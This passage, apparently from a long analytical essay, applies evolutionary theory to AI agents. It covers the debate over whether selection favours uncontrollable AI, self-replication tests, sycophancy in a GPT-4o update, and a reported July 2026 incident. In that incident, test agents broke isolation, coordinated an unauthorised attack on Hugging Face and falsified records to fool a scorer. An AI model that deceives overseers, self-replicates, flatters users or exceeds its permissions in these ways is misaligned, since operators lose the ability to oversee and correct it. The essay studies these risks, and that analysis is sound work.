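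The philosophers attribute these results to consumer preferences, regulation and liability, not to competition alone. Aviation also has an advantage over many AI markets because crashes are public, investigators can usually find the cause, and the customers are on board. A company whose agent skips safety tests may never find out, and the people harmed may be someone else's customers. Competition can then favor the cheaper agent even if every buyer would prefer the safer one.

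Boudry and Friederich consider two other differences between reactors and AI. Reactors fail in a limited number of ways that engineers can study in advance, while a general-purpose AI could cause harm in many unrelated ways. They reply that wide use will also bring wide testing, with many kinds of selectors imposing many requirements. The second difference is that AI systems are opaque. They reply that plants and animals were also opaque to the people who bred them before modern genetics. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when potato varieties turned poisonous, but it did not become blind selection for selfishness.

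Neither reply shows that testers will notice poor record-keeping. Wide use gives testers more faults to look for, and opacity makes each fault harder to find.

The two philosophers do agree with Hendrycks about one situation. They expect that AI systems competing for many generations, and reproducing without human supervision, would come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. They call this "going feral".

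Even then, they think very intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. They see a long-term trend in this direction, since people have already taken over much of the evolution of crops, livestock and technology. But an agent can control its own design without controlling the population it belongs to. The self-designing programs in Harris's model, for example, still compete for computing power. To end that competition, the agents would need a way to limit one another's reproduction.

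### Why breeding might not last

In April 2026 the virus-evolution researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and Szathmáry published a more pessimistic account in *PNAS*. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution (abstract reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*). They suggest that it could bring about a major transition, a change in the kind of thing that evolves. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts seven or eight earlier major transitions in nearly four billion years.

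The three scientists describe a *breeder scenario*, in which people set the criteria and decide which AI systems are copied, and an *ecosystem scenario*, in which AI systems are copied without human approval and their surroundings determine which spread. They expect cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation in the ecosystem scenario, and say these appear even in very simple digital systems. These behaviours do not require high intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects.

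They do not claim that AI has left the breeder scenario, but they think current methods, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, are moving it closer to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that the Darwin Gödel Machine is still a breeding programme because people chose the coding tests that determine which of its agents have offspring.

A breeder who controls the test used to decide which agents are copied can still get the wrong result. This happened to Zhang and colleagues when an agent removed the markers that their hallucination test relied on.

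The scientists expect breeders to lose control mainly because AI developers select for intelligence. Farmers have selected cattle for milk and sheep for wool, traits that do not help an animal escape. Greater intelligence narrows the cognitive gap that lets people control other species. Boudry points out that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control.

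Chess programs show that skill need not bring a desire for power, but they are a weak test of the scientists' worry because they can only choose moves. An agent that can run code and use passwords has many more ways to escape if it is skilled. A better test would compare agents with the same access but different abilities, and neither side offers one.

The scientists also object that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and thousands of users and competitors then choose which versions to keep. They think this resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry replies that domestication has usually worked this way. Thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners selected for different traits, so breeds diverged. He thinks AI systems are less likely to converge on one selfish type when they have so many different selectors.

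Selectors who want different things may copy different kinds of agents, which is a good reason to doubt that all agents will come to seek power. The argument is weaker for traits that almost any selector would favor. A spammer, a bank and a hobbyist may have different goals, but all of them might keep an agent that costs less because it documents less. Having many selectors also makes a bad variant harder to withdraw, because when one user deletes it, everyone else's copies keep running.

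Another objection is that a company may select agents for docility, but after release a social media platform selects them for engagement and criminals select them for evading filters. Boudry accepts this but calls the platform and the criminals breeders with bad aims, like the tobacco companies that designed cigarettes to be addictive. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, since an agent chosen for evading filters will evade them whatever the process is called. But the distinction affects the remedy, because laws can deter people who deliberately choose evasive agents, while a manager who favours one by accident needs better information.

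### Whether deception needs a stake in survival

In July 2026 *PNAS* published a letter from Boudry and a short reply from the three scientists. Boudry and the scientists still disagreed about what would count as deception by an AI system.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, defines biological deception as sending false information in a way that benefits the sender's survival or reproduction, whether or not the sender intends it. A moth doesn't know that its markings are deceptive, but its genes are copied more often if the markings work. Boudry argues that a deployed language model is different because its future propagation does not depend on whether it fools anyone. When a model produces a lie, it is continuing a pattern in its training text, just as it would be if it declared its love in a romantic story.

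To support this view he quotes Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about nanotechnology and AI. In an essay, Drexler says that selection in machine learning operates on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems facing pressure to survive. An optimiser changes the numbers in a network to improve its score, and researchers keep the architectures and methods that produce good scores. Networks don't have to compete with each other to survive, so there is no obvious reason for them to develop an instinct for self-preservation.

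Drexler adds that developers increasingly combine many specialised models, which run only while a task requires them. Such a system may have no lasting unit whose survival could be at stake.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answers that deception gives an AI system leverage over people whether the deception evolved or emerged from training. The system could use that leverage to gain further abilities, including replication with heritable variation, which would make the ecosystem scenario possible. This argument does not assume that the system had a stake at the start, but it depends on several further steps, and the reply does not estimate how likely any of them is.

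Boudry's definition also covers more than he allows. The moth's markings mislead others, which helps it leave more copies. Operators can create the same feedback loop by launching more copies of agents that look reliable. The coding agent with the logging fault would spread this way. The variant would become more common even though no individual instance gains anything, just as no individual moth gains anything by understanding its markings.

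Drexler's account of training allows a similar loop. If a grader gives high scores to false reports of success, the optimiser will strengthen the parameters that produce them, and researchers may keep the training method because the scores look good. The resulting model could mislead graders without having any drive to survive. Selection on parameters and procedures is therefore a good reason to doubt that agents will have animal instincts by default, but it is not a good reason to doubt that they will learn to look better than they are.

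### Breeders who see only behaviour

The three scientists argue that evaluation of complex AI systems will inevitably be "phenotypic". Evaluators will judge a system by what it does because they will not understand its inner workings well enough, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts that this carries some risk but replies that breeders selected dogs by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes.

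Evaluators can miss rare failures that happen often once an agent is widely used. Suppose an agent fails badly once in every 100,000 tasks. If evaluators test it on 10,000 representative tasks, they have a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If customers then give it 10 million tasks a day, it will fail about 100 times daily. Evaluators would need about 300,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and more if the agent fails only in circumstances that the tests leave out.

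Dog breeders could tolerate this problem because a dangerous dog can bite only a few people. Exact copies of an agent share its faults, and the same trigger can set off those faults in all of them on the same day. But AI developers can also test the same model thousands of times, search its network for warning signs and edit what they find. A medieval breeder could do none of this, so the comparison with dogs understates both the danger and the available tools.

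It also matters how accurately a test measures controllability. Suppose more capable agents tend to be less controllable, with an invented correlation of −0.3 between the two traits, and developers keep the most capable fifth of a large set of variants without considering controllability. If both traits follow a bell curve, the variants they keep will on average be 1.4 standard deviations more capable than the full set and, though nobody intended it, 0.42 standard deviations less controllable.

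To avoid this, the developers could add a controllability score to their ranking. If the score has a correlation of $r$ with real controllability, and $b$ is the weight they give it relative to capability, the average controllability of the chosen variants stays the same when

$$b = \frac{0.3}{r}$$

With a perfect test of controllability, breeders would need to weight it only 0.3 times as heavily as capability. If test scores had a correlation of only 0.1 with actual controllability, breeders would need to weight them three times as heavily as capability, and would give up a great deal of capability as a result. A test with no correlation would be useless at any weight. If agents had learned to game the test, the correlation might be negative, and selecting on the scores would then make agents less controllable.

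Breeders who see only behaviour can select safely if what they see is a good guide to the behaviour they care about. The history of dog breeding suggests that this is possible for temperament, which owners observe every day, but it provides little evidence about behaviour that appears only when nobody is watching.

### Weeds that came to look like rice

Human choice favoured concealment in rice farming. For centuries, people have weeded rice fields by hand, pulling up the plants they could tell apart from rice. The weeds that looked most like the crop survived to produce seed. Biologists call this Vavilovian mimicry, after the Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov.

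Chu-Yu Ye and colleagues (2019), in *Genomic evidence of human selection on Vavilovian mimicry*, compared the genomes of barnyard grass populations from China's Yangtze basin. Ordinary barnyard grass spreads its stems outwards, but the mimics grow more upright, so their seedlings resemble rice. The researchers estimated that the mimics evolved from non-mimics about 1,000 years ago, and found signs of selection in regions containing 87 genes that probably affect the plant's shape, including *LAZY1*, a key gene for stem angle.

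Barnyard grass lives for a year, so the change took at most about 1,000 generations. In a simple two-type model, an advantage of less than 1% per generation would be enough to take a type from one plant in 10,000 to half the population in that time. Farmers could therefore have produced the mimicry without weeding very thoroughly.

The farmers pursued a clear aim for generations and got the opposite of what they wanted. This is an important counterexample to any claim that selection by intelligent people will favour what those people value. It also closely fits the narrower argument about oversight, because the result didn't depend on the weeds having intentions, and the farmers could act only on what they could see.

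Boudry and Friederich could fairly answer that nobody had domesticated the weeds. Farmers chose which rice to sow, but barnyard grass sowed itself, and the farmers could only remove it afterwards. An AI company usually has more control, because it decides which agents to launch as well as which to shut down, and it can change its test within days. Its position becomes more like the farmers' when other people can copy the model, or when it keeps launching whatever has survived its checks.

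### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It thought this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Before the release, the standard evaluations looked good and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead.

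In the Price equation, the new training signal's effect belongs to the transmission term, and the choice to release the new version, partly because trial users liked it, was selection. Both went wrong because people's immediate reactions were a poor guide to what was good for them. Cowen expected people to copy the AIs that please them, and in this case that preference made the product worse.

The episode also supports Boudry and Friederich's argument. OpenAI controlled the copying of the model, so it could replace the new version for everyone once it recognised the problem. If OpenAI had published the weights, anyone who preferred the flattering version could have kept it.

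This case was easy to correct for two reasons. Users could see the flattery and complained in public almost immediately, whereas a habit of hiding errors would have produced fewer complaints and might even have raised the ratings. The company also had an earlier version to return to, which it would not always have if a problem took years to emerge.

Users can also make withdrawal harder. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users objected, and the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. User demand was enough to keep the model available, even though the model had done nothing to preserve itself.

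### How complete must control be?

The three scientists' main recommendation is to keep AI reproduction under centralised human control, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says must be "absolute and complete". They argue that imperfect control selects for AI systems that can evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They also propose treating model variants as genetic material, so that authorities would regulate how weights and modifications are passed on as well as how finished products are used.

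The warning about imperfect control is sound, but containment doesn't require perfect control. Imagine a million copies of an uncontrolled agent, each of which makes one new copy a day. Defenders remove 60% of the ordinary copies every day, so their number falls by a fifth daily. One hundred of the million belong to a variant that is harder to find, which loses only 40% of its copies a day and so grows by a fifth. The total falls for 23 days to about 12,500 copies, most of them the resistant variant, and then starts to rise.

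Defenders who stopped counting after three weeks would think they had almost won. They could eliminate both types without catching every copy. Each type doubles daily before removal, so it dies out if defenders remove more than half of its copies every day. But they would fail against a variant that consistently lost less than half of its copies, and the longer the population survives, the more time such a variant has to appear.

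Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, so the two sides largely agree on that policy, but they disagree about the reasoning behind a broader one. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. They want governments to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

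Boudry objects that this ignores the harm that precautions can do. For example, when governments suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of rare blood clots, they left people exposed to COVID, which caused many more clots. He allows that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment. His objection is strongest against central control of all AI copying, which would burden millions of harmless uses. A ban on agents that replicate without approval would be much less of a burden, because few people need such agents.

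A regulator would still have to know when a system had become evolvable. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking for five properties:

- the system can create new instances on its own;
- prompts, memories, tools, code or other parts persist from one version to the next;
- the system can vary, for example by rewriting or merging those parts;
- rewards, market success or survival determine which variants continue;
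- the system has access to browsers, cloud computing or other outside resources.

They also want developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and model merges, and to make every agent variant revocable. Agents should not be able to rent cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision. These measures suit the way agents inherit traits better than rules about weights alone do, because a trait can pass through a memory file while the weights stay the same.

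The ecosystem scenario differs from a company updating its product mainly in the first of the five properties, reproduction on the system's own initiative. An ordinary commercial agent may already have saved memory, internet access and a market that rewards success, and its developers can vary it. Rana and Singh's proposal would be more useful if it specified how much of each property should trigger controls.

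### Evidence that AI systems can reproduce without approval

RepliBench, a test of self-replication that the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, contains 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover obtaining resources, acquiring a model's weights, installing a copy on another computer and keeping it running. The best of the five models tested had better than even odds of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the groups. The models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled with identity checks and with keeping agents running reliably. The institute's researchers concluded that those models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication. Developers have since released far more capable models, so the results are better evidence of which steps are difficult than of what current agents can do.

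Other researchers have tested the whole copying process in the laboratory. Xudong Pan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves. Some used models small enough to run on a personal computer. Müller and colleagues cite this as evidence of self-replication without explicit prompting. They also cite a 2026 paper, *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate*, in which models exploited weaknesses in other computers to copy themselves without authorisation.

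These experiments show that an AI system can produce a copy. To spread, an agent must leave more than one successful copy on average before somebody removes it. Suppose each agent makes five attempts. If 15% succeed, it leaves an average of 0.75 copies, and a lineage that starts with one agent will average four agents in total, including the original. If 25% succeed, the average is 1.25 copies and the lineage can grow indefinitely, although it still has a 55% chance of dying out by chance.

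Laboratory success rates cannot show which side of that line an agent would be on, because researchers usually supply the computer and the opportunity, and nobody tries to stop the copies. Outside the laboratory, the agent would have to pay for computing power or steal it, and keep doing so as owners repaired their systems. The largest models need expensive hardware, which makes their copies easier to notice.

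Natural selection requires heritable variation, so agents that spread only as identical copies would not be undergoing it, however long they kept spreading. They could still cause great harm, as computer viruses do. An agent that edits its own instructions and passes the edited version on to its copies would introduce heritable variation without retraining any weights.

As of October 2026, the public evidence for AI systems reproducing without approval consists mainly of tests of this kind. Neither side in the *PNAS* exchange cites a population of AI agents that has sustained itself outside a laboratory for many generations without human support. Müller and colleagues say that the self-replication seen so far did not result from evolution but could allow a transition to the ecosystem scenario. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 acted outside their permissions, but breaking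 into a computer is different from making copies there that go on to reproduce.

Boudry nevertheless thinks that somebody will probably release self-replicating agents eventually, by accident or on purpose. Breeding may also end without a clear moment when it stops. A company can give its agents a budget and let them launch others without anyone approving each copy. If the agents also decide which instructions and memories to pass on, people no longer choose what gets copied, even though they still own the computers and can turn them off.

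## Coordination among copies and the level at which selection acts

So far, populations of agents have changed because some agents left more copies than others, or because descendants differed from their parents. Agents that can exchange messages can also change without any copying. If one agent finds a shortcut and tells a thousand others, all of them could be using it within an hour, without anyone launching or shutting down an agent. A model that tracks slow changes in the frequency of variants would miss this. In the Price equation, each agent would count as its own single descendant, so the selection term would be zero.

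This objection combines three claims that need different evidence:

- **Coordination can outrun selection.** Agents may change their conduct much faster than differences in copying could change it.
- **Coordination can suppress selection within a group.** If members cannot gain copies at one another's expense, selfish members have no advantage.
- **Coordination can move selection up a level.** Groups that work well together may grow faster than groups that do not, so that selection acts on groups.

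Only the claim about speed makes Darwinian models less useful. The models still apply if selection acts on groups, and groups could be selected for being hard to oversee just as single agents could.

### Selection within and between groups

Suppose two companies each run 100 agents, some of which share their findings with the rest. Sharing takes time, so within each company the agents that share leave fewer copies than the others. But all the agents in a company benefit from the findings, so the company with more sharing grows faster.

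| | Company A | Company B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that share, before | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 50% |
| Copies each sharer leaves | 2 | 1 | |
| Copies each non-sharer leaves | 2.5 | 1.5 | |
| Agents that share, after | 160 of 210 (76%) | 20 of 140 (14%) | 51% |

Sharing becomes rarer in both companies and yet more common overall. When copies are exact, the Price equation splits the change into a part between groups and a part within them:

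$$\Delta\bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(W, Z) + \mathrm{E}\left[\mathrm{Cov}_g(w, z)\right]$$

Here $W$ and $Z$ are a group's average relative fitness and average trait, and $\mathrm{Cov}_g$ is the covariance inside one group. In the example, competition between the companies adds 6.0 percentage points and competition inside them subtracts 4.6. Suppressing selection within groups leaves only selection between them. If each company copied all its agents at the same rate, whatever they did, the second term would be zero and the share would rise to 56%.

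*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment on two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. Researchers put a mixture of both into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they kept 30 wells and used each to start two new ones. When they chose the wells at random, the green strain, which grows slightly faster, had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the wells closest to an even mixture, both strains survived. The bacteria did not coordinate, so selection between groups does not require coordination, though it does require someone or something that makes whole groups succeed or fail together.

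### Hamilton's rule and identical copies

Why would an agent help another at a cost to itself? In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favours such help. It does so when

$$rb > c$$

where $c$ is the number of offspring the helper gives up, $b$ is the number the recipient gains, and $r$ is their relatedness. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so helping a sibling spreads if the sibling gains more than two offspring for each one the helper loses.

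The rule follows from the selection term of the Price equation. Let $z$ be 1 for an agent that helps and 0 for one that does not, and let $z'$ be the same thing for its partner. If the agent's fitness is $a - cz + bz'$, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) \propto -c\,\mathrm{Var}(z) + b\,\mathrm{Cov}(z',z)$$

This is positive when $rb > c$, where $r = \mathrm{Cov}(z',z)/\mathrm{Var}(z)$ is relatedness. Relatedness measures how well an agent's own trait predicts the trait of those it interacts with, compared with the population as a whole.

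If an agent deals only with exact copies of itself, $z'$ always equals $z$ and $r$ is 1. Help then spreads whenever the partner's benefit, $b$, exceeds the helper's loss, $c$. If partners meet at random, $r$ is 0 and no help that involves a loss to the helper spreads. The two companies fall in between. If we treat an agent's whole company as its partner, $r = 0.36$, $b = 1.67$ and $c = 0.5$. Sharing therefore increases, because $rb$ is 0.6, which is greater than $c$.

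Relatedness ($r$) is 1 only when the help goes exclusively to the helper's copies. An agent that posts a tip where rival agents can read it helps them as much as it helps its own copies, so $r$ falls. If every agent in the population were the same variant, $r$ would be undefined, because there would be no variation for selection to act on.

Hamilton's rule may predict little about present AI agents, because it describes which traits selection will favour over many rounds of copying. A worker bee helps her sisters because selection shaped her ancestors, whereas an AI agent's readiness to help comes mostly from its training. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, had a relatedness of 1 with its opponent but was trained to beat it. Developers could equally train unrelated models to cooperate. Knowing what developers rewarded is more useful for predicting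 whether two agents will help each other than knowing whether they share weights.

Copies may also arrive at matching plans without either favouring the other, because the same weights tend to produce similar output in the same situation. This similarity weakens once the copies have different information or different jobs.

Relatedness would start to matter if operators repeatedly copied whole teams based on their output. Variants whose copies helped one another would then spread whenever the help added more to the team's output than it took away. This predicts which variants would become common later, but not what any existing team will do.

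### Shulman's superorganisms

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) makes the strongest case that copies would act as one unit. An emulation is software that imitates a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He applied the argument to intelligent software in general in a 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

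Shulman argues that if emulations are cheap to copy, people will make more until wages barely cover the cost of running them. Even a modest advantage in productivity then lets one lineage outbid the rest for computers. He thinks a willingness to be deleted gives a very large advantage. An employer could save a worker at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. It could also try different kinds of training on thousands of copies and keep only the best. Workers who cared about their own survival would resist these practices.

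He thinks some people would accept such terms. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk of death, provided that copies carry on their work. An emulation that plans to make two copies and cares equally about both has a reason to make them care about each other.

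Much of this advantage disappears for AI agents. Companies already end instances when a task is done and start new ones from the same files. Since any operator can do this, it gives no lineage an edge over the others. Shulman's account of how a group could keep its aims the same carries over better. Copies drift apart as they have different experiences, so he proposes replacing each one after a short time with a fresh copy of the saved state. If each copy has a 0.1% chance per hour of changing its aims, 63% will have changed after 1,000 hours without resets. Resetting every eight hours keeps that share below 1%.

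The economist Robin Hanson was unconvinced. In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, he points out that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly, and that both organisms and organisations share values more fully at small scales than at large ones. Frequent resets would also slow innovation, because copies that adapt to different jobs may not be able to easily merge what they have learned. He thinks contracts and property rights could achieve most of the gains at less cost. He expects some coordination among copies trained for the same range of work, but sees no reason for it to extend to a whole civilisation.

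Shulman argues that superorganisms would still compete with one another, and that this could force them to adopt changes that raise output at the risk of altering their values. He thinks only a singleton (a single authority strong enough to control the whole process) could end that competition. So even if he is right about copies, selection would continue among fewer and larger competitors, each harder to resist than a single agent.

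### How cancers break a group of copies

An animal's body is a familiar example of a group of near-identical copies. Its cells descend from one fertilised egg, and most of them work for the body and leave no descendants beyond it. But a mutation can make a cell ignore the signals to stop dividing, and its descendants then multiply at the body's expense. Rainey gives this as an example of conflict between levels of selection. High relatedness among the other cells does not prevent this, because the mutant differs from them in how it responds to those signals.

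Most tumours die with their host. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) discusses exceptions in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish, whose cancers pass from one animal to another and have become long-lived lineages of their own.

For something similar to happen in a group of AI agents, a heritable change would have to make one copy multiply faster than the rest. Exact copying makes such a change unlikely in the weights, but agents can edit their notes. An agent might write "start two helpers for every job" in its notes and hand the notes to each helper. After 14 doublings there would be more than 16,000 such agents, and they could use up a company's computing budget without anyone intending it.

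Animals limit this problem by starting each generation from a single cell, which leaves most of the body's mutations behind. Operators can do the same by starting every team from one checked set of files and discarding the notes. This uses Shulman's reset for a different purpose and has the drawback Hanson identified, that useful lessons are lost along with harmful ones. A more direct safeguard is to give agents no power to launch others, so that an agent that still behaves badly cannot multiply by doing so.

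### When a group becomes an individual

A group of agents can coordinate closely without natural selection acting on the group as a whole. In a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg discuss what such selection would require and suggest that people and AI might one day form a single evolutionary individual. The paper's opening, reprinted in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025), defines a transition in individuality as an event in which independent units become parts of a larger one that is subject to selection as a whole. Single cells became multicellular organisms in this way, and two kinds of microbe likewise merged to form the complex cell, from which all animals and plants descend.

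For selection to act on a composite, the composite itself must vary, reproduce and pass on its traits, according to *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. The parts usually lose some capacity of their own. Griesemer and Shavit (2023), in *Scaffolding individuality*, describe a transition in individuality as joining a new reproducing collective while losing the capacity to reproduce independently.

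Rainey distinguishes three ways in which people and AI might approach this:

- AI systems persist and influence which people do well, but do not reproduce. He thinks current language models broadly fit this description. No human–AI composite has offspring here, so there is no new individual.
- AI systems reproduce and evolve as lineages of their own, and form lasting partnerships with people.
- Children receive AI systems derived from their parents' systems, under some stable social rule, so that the combination passes from one generation to the next.

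This can happen without anyone intending it, as in Rainey's example of a pond where bacteria can reach oxygen only by forming mats around reeds. Each mat eventually sinks, and cells from a surviving mat settle on the empty reed. Because the reeds keep the mats apart and a single cell founds each new one, mats begin to vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. Selection can then act on each mat as if it were an organism, even though the bacteria have no ability to form one.

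Companies could provide a similar structure. Yudkowsky denied that companies evolve because nobody can copy the senior staff into a new firm. Rainey notes that a company might store its routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in AI systems that can be copied. New companies built from those systems would resemble the old one, and markets could then select among combinations of business and AI. He expects such companies to keep the employees who comply with the AI's routines. If he is right, selection among companies could weaken oversight, because employees who question the system might also catch its mistakes.

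In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), Hochberg says such a transition would not necessarily be threatening, because earlier ones produced more complex and stable forms of life. Rainey's later paper is less reassuring. The microbe that became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell's energy, lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus. People might end up in a similar position, and having built the AI would not protect them.

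This is all speculative, and becoming an evolutionary individual is different from having a single mind, a distinction that Shi (2026) develops in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, in response to Rainey and Hochberg. For teams of AI agents, the practical criterion is whether teams are copied whole. If a company founds new teams by copying a successful one, including its division of labour and shared notes, selection can act on teams. If the company instead assembles every team from scratch, even a team that coordinates very well may leave no descendants.

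### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some found a way to leave messages in shared storage, and many later joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face. Investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

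One agent started the board late on 8 July to look for help with a task it could not solve. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted. Early on the morning of 11 July, about a fifth of the agents on the board were working on the attack, and by that afternoon over 90% were.

The odds that an agent was taking part rose 36-fold in about half a day. A variant with the 1.85% advantage from the earlier illustration would need about 195 generations for the same change, or nearly four years of weekly relaunches. The agents changed their behavior because they read about a method that worked. OpenAI launched more agents during those days, but nothing in the investigators' account suggests that it chose them based on what earlier agents had done on the board. So the incident is strong evidence that coordination can change a population's behavior faster than selection can.

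Concealment spread in the same way. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their records for cheating. They developed ways to falsify the records and shared these methods on the board. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contain falsified entries. These were small tests aimed at the scorer, not at people. Even so, a technique that makes agents harder to oversee spread from a few agents to dozens within days, without producing more copies of any of them.

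Something like selection acted on the agents' working habits. On 9 July an agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, and nobody used it. Another agent came up with the idea independently about five hours later, others copied it, and mailboxes eventually appeared in more than 19,000 messages. Some agents began signing their messages cryptographically on 13 July, after one had accidentally impersonated another, and agents that joined the board later adopted the practice. These habits varied, spread at different rates and outlasted the agents that invented them. A Darwinian model might describe the habits fairly well, though we can learn little about the agents from it.

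The incident also helps test whether copies act as a superorganism. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model, and many of them took risks for what they called the "collective". Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own task, to learn something useful to the others. But most volunteers had little time left or believed they would fail anyway, so they had little to lose. One agent abandoned its experiment because the risk to its own task was too high, although hundreds of others might have used the result. Another promised to take part, then tried to delay until others pressured it. These two agents seem to have valued their own success more than that of their copies.

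The remaining 5% or so were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which cooperated on the same board despite being a different model. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some circumstances. That would explain the cooperation without relatedness, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose.

Wijk and colleagues also found the kinds of failures Hanson would expect. Agents overwrote one another's work and misunderstood who was in charge. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody answered.

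The incident does not test whether coordination suppresses selection within a group or moves it up to competition between groups, because the agents had no means of multiplying through what they did on the board. They had similar tasks, many of them impossible, which gave them a common interest that agents working for different customers would lack. The 90% figure covers only agents that were already using the board, and most of the tens of thousands of agents never used it. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and they warn that it may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was.

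### Acting on every copy at once

People can also act quickly, because whoever controls a model can withdraw or update every copy in a single step. OpenAI did this with the flattering version of GPT-4o, and after the July incident it deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. Natural selection has no equivalent, since no predator can remove a whole species that quickly.

Withdrawal works only if somebody notices in time. Suppose agents can change their conduct in half a day and people review their logs once a week. On average, a change will go unreviewed for three and a half days, and the agents will have been acting on it for most of that time. The board was active for more than four days before Hugging Face shut the attackers out on 13 July. Many of them had already stopped early on 12 July, when a large number of runs ended at the same moment for reasons the investigators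 could not establish. The board grew much quieter after that, which suggests that deliberately stopping the agents earlier would have been effective.

A recall must also reach whatever carries the behaviour. On 6 July, before the attack, OpenAI replaced the storage system that agents had been using for an earlier message board, which erased every message. It started new runs on 7 July, and by the next afternoon agents were communicating through the storage system again. They did not need the old messages because the models already tended to create such boards, and deleting the messages did not change that.

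The opposite mistake is to replace the agents and leave their messages in place. When an agent in the test was reset, it lost its recent memory, but its posts stayed on the board, where it and other agents could read them. One agent that was running out of time passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task, and the newcomer then directed much of the work. New instances with clean memories can resume an old plan within minutes if they can read how far their predecessors got.

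The other condition is that the developer controls the copies. The developer cannot recall copies of public weights, or copies that agents run on computers it does not own, so coordinating agents would keep their speed advantage in those cases.

Even a complete recall may not eliminate a behaviour that has entered another model's training data. If a developer trains its next model on transcripts from the old one, every later copy could inherit a habit the agents adopted in an afternoon. The investigation also did not cover whether the research model's output had been used in this way.

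## How arms races run in organisms and in evolving programs

Every recall or new check changes what the next variant of an agent has to get past. Biologists use the term *coevolution* when two populations each evolve in response to the other. They have studied it mainly in predators and prey and in parasites and hosts, and computer scientists have reproduced it in programs. Both areas of research are relevant to the claim that monitors and the agents that evade them are in an arms race.

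An arms race is repeated adaptation by two parties, each in response to the other's last change. It can take several courses:

- Escalation: both sides keep improving, so today's parasites would do better than their ancestors against the same hosts.
- Cycling: both sides keep changing but return to old forms, and neither improves overall.
- Collapse: one side finds something the other cannot answer, and the other dies out or stops adapting.
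- Disengagement: one side becomes so strong that it beats every opponent, and the losers can no longer improve through selection.

Disengagement follows from the Price equation. If every parasite infects every host, all hosts do equally badly, even those close to a working defence. Fitness then doesn't covary with any trait, so the selection term is zero.

Some biologists reserve "arms race" for escalation and "Red Queen" for cycling, but usage varies. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Reveals 70 Million Years of Host-Parasite Genetic Arms Race* (2024) uses both names for one process, in which hosts escape their parasites, the parasites adapt, and the sequence repeats.

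### The Red Queen hypothesis

In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen used the fossil record to study how long groups of organisms last. He found that a group's chance of dying out depended on its way of life but not on its age. If 10% of the genera in some group of organisms disappear every million years, a genus that has already lasted 50 million years is as likely to disappear in the next million as a new one. This is surprising because one would expect 50 million years of natural selection to have made the older genus better at surviving.

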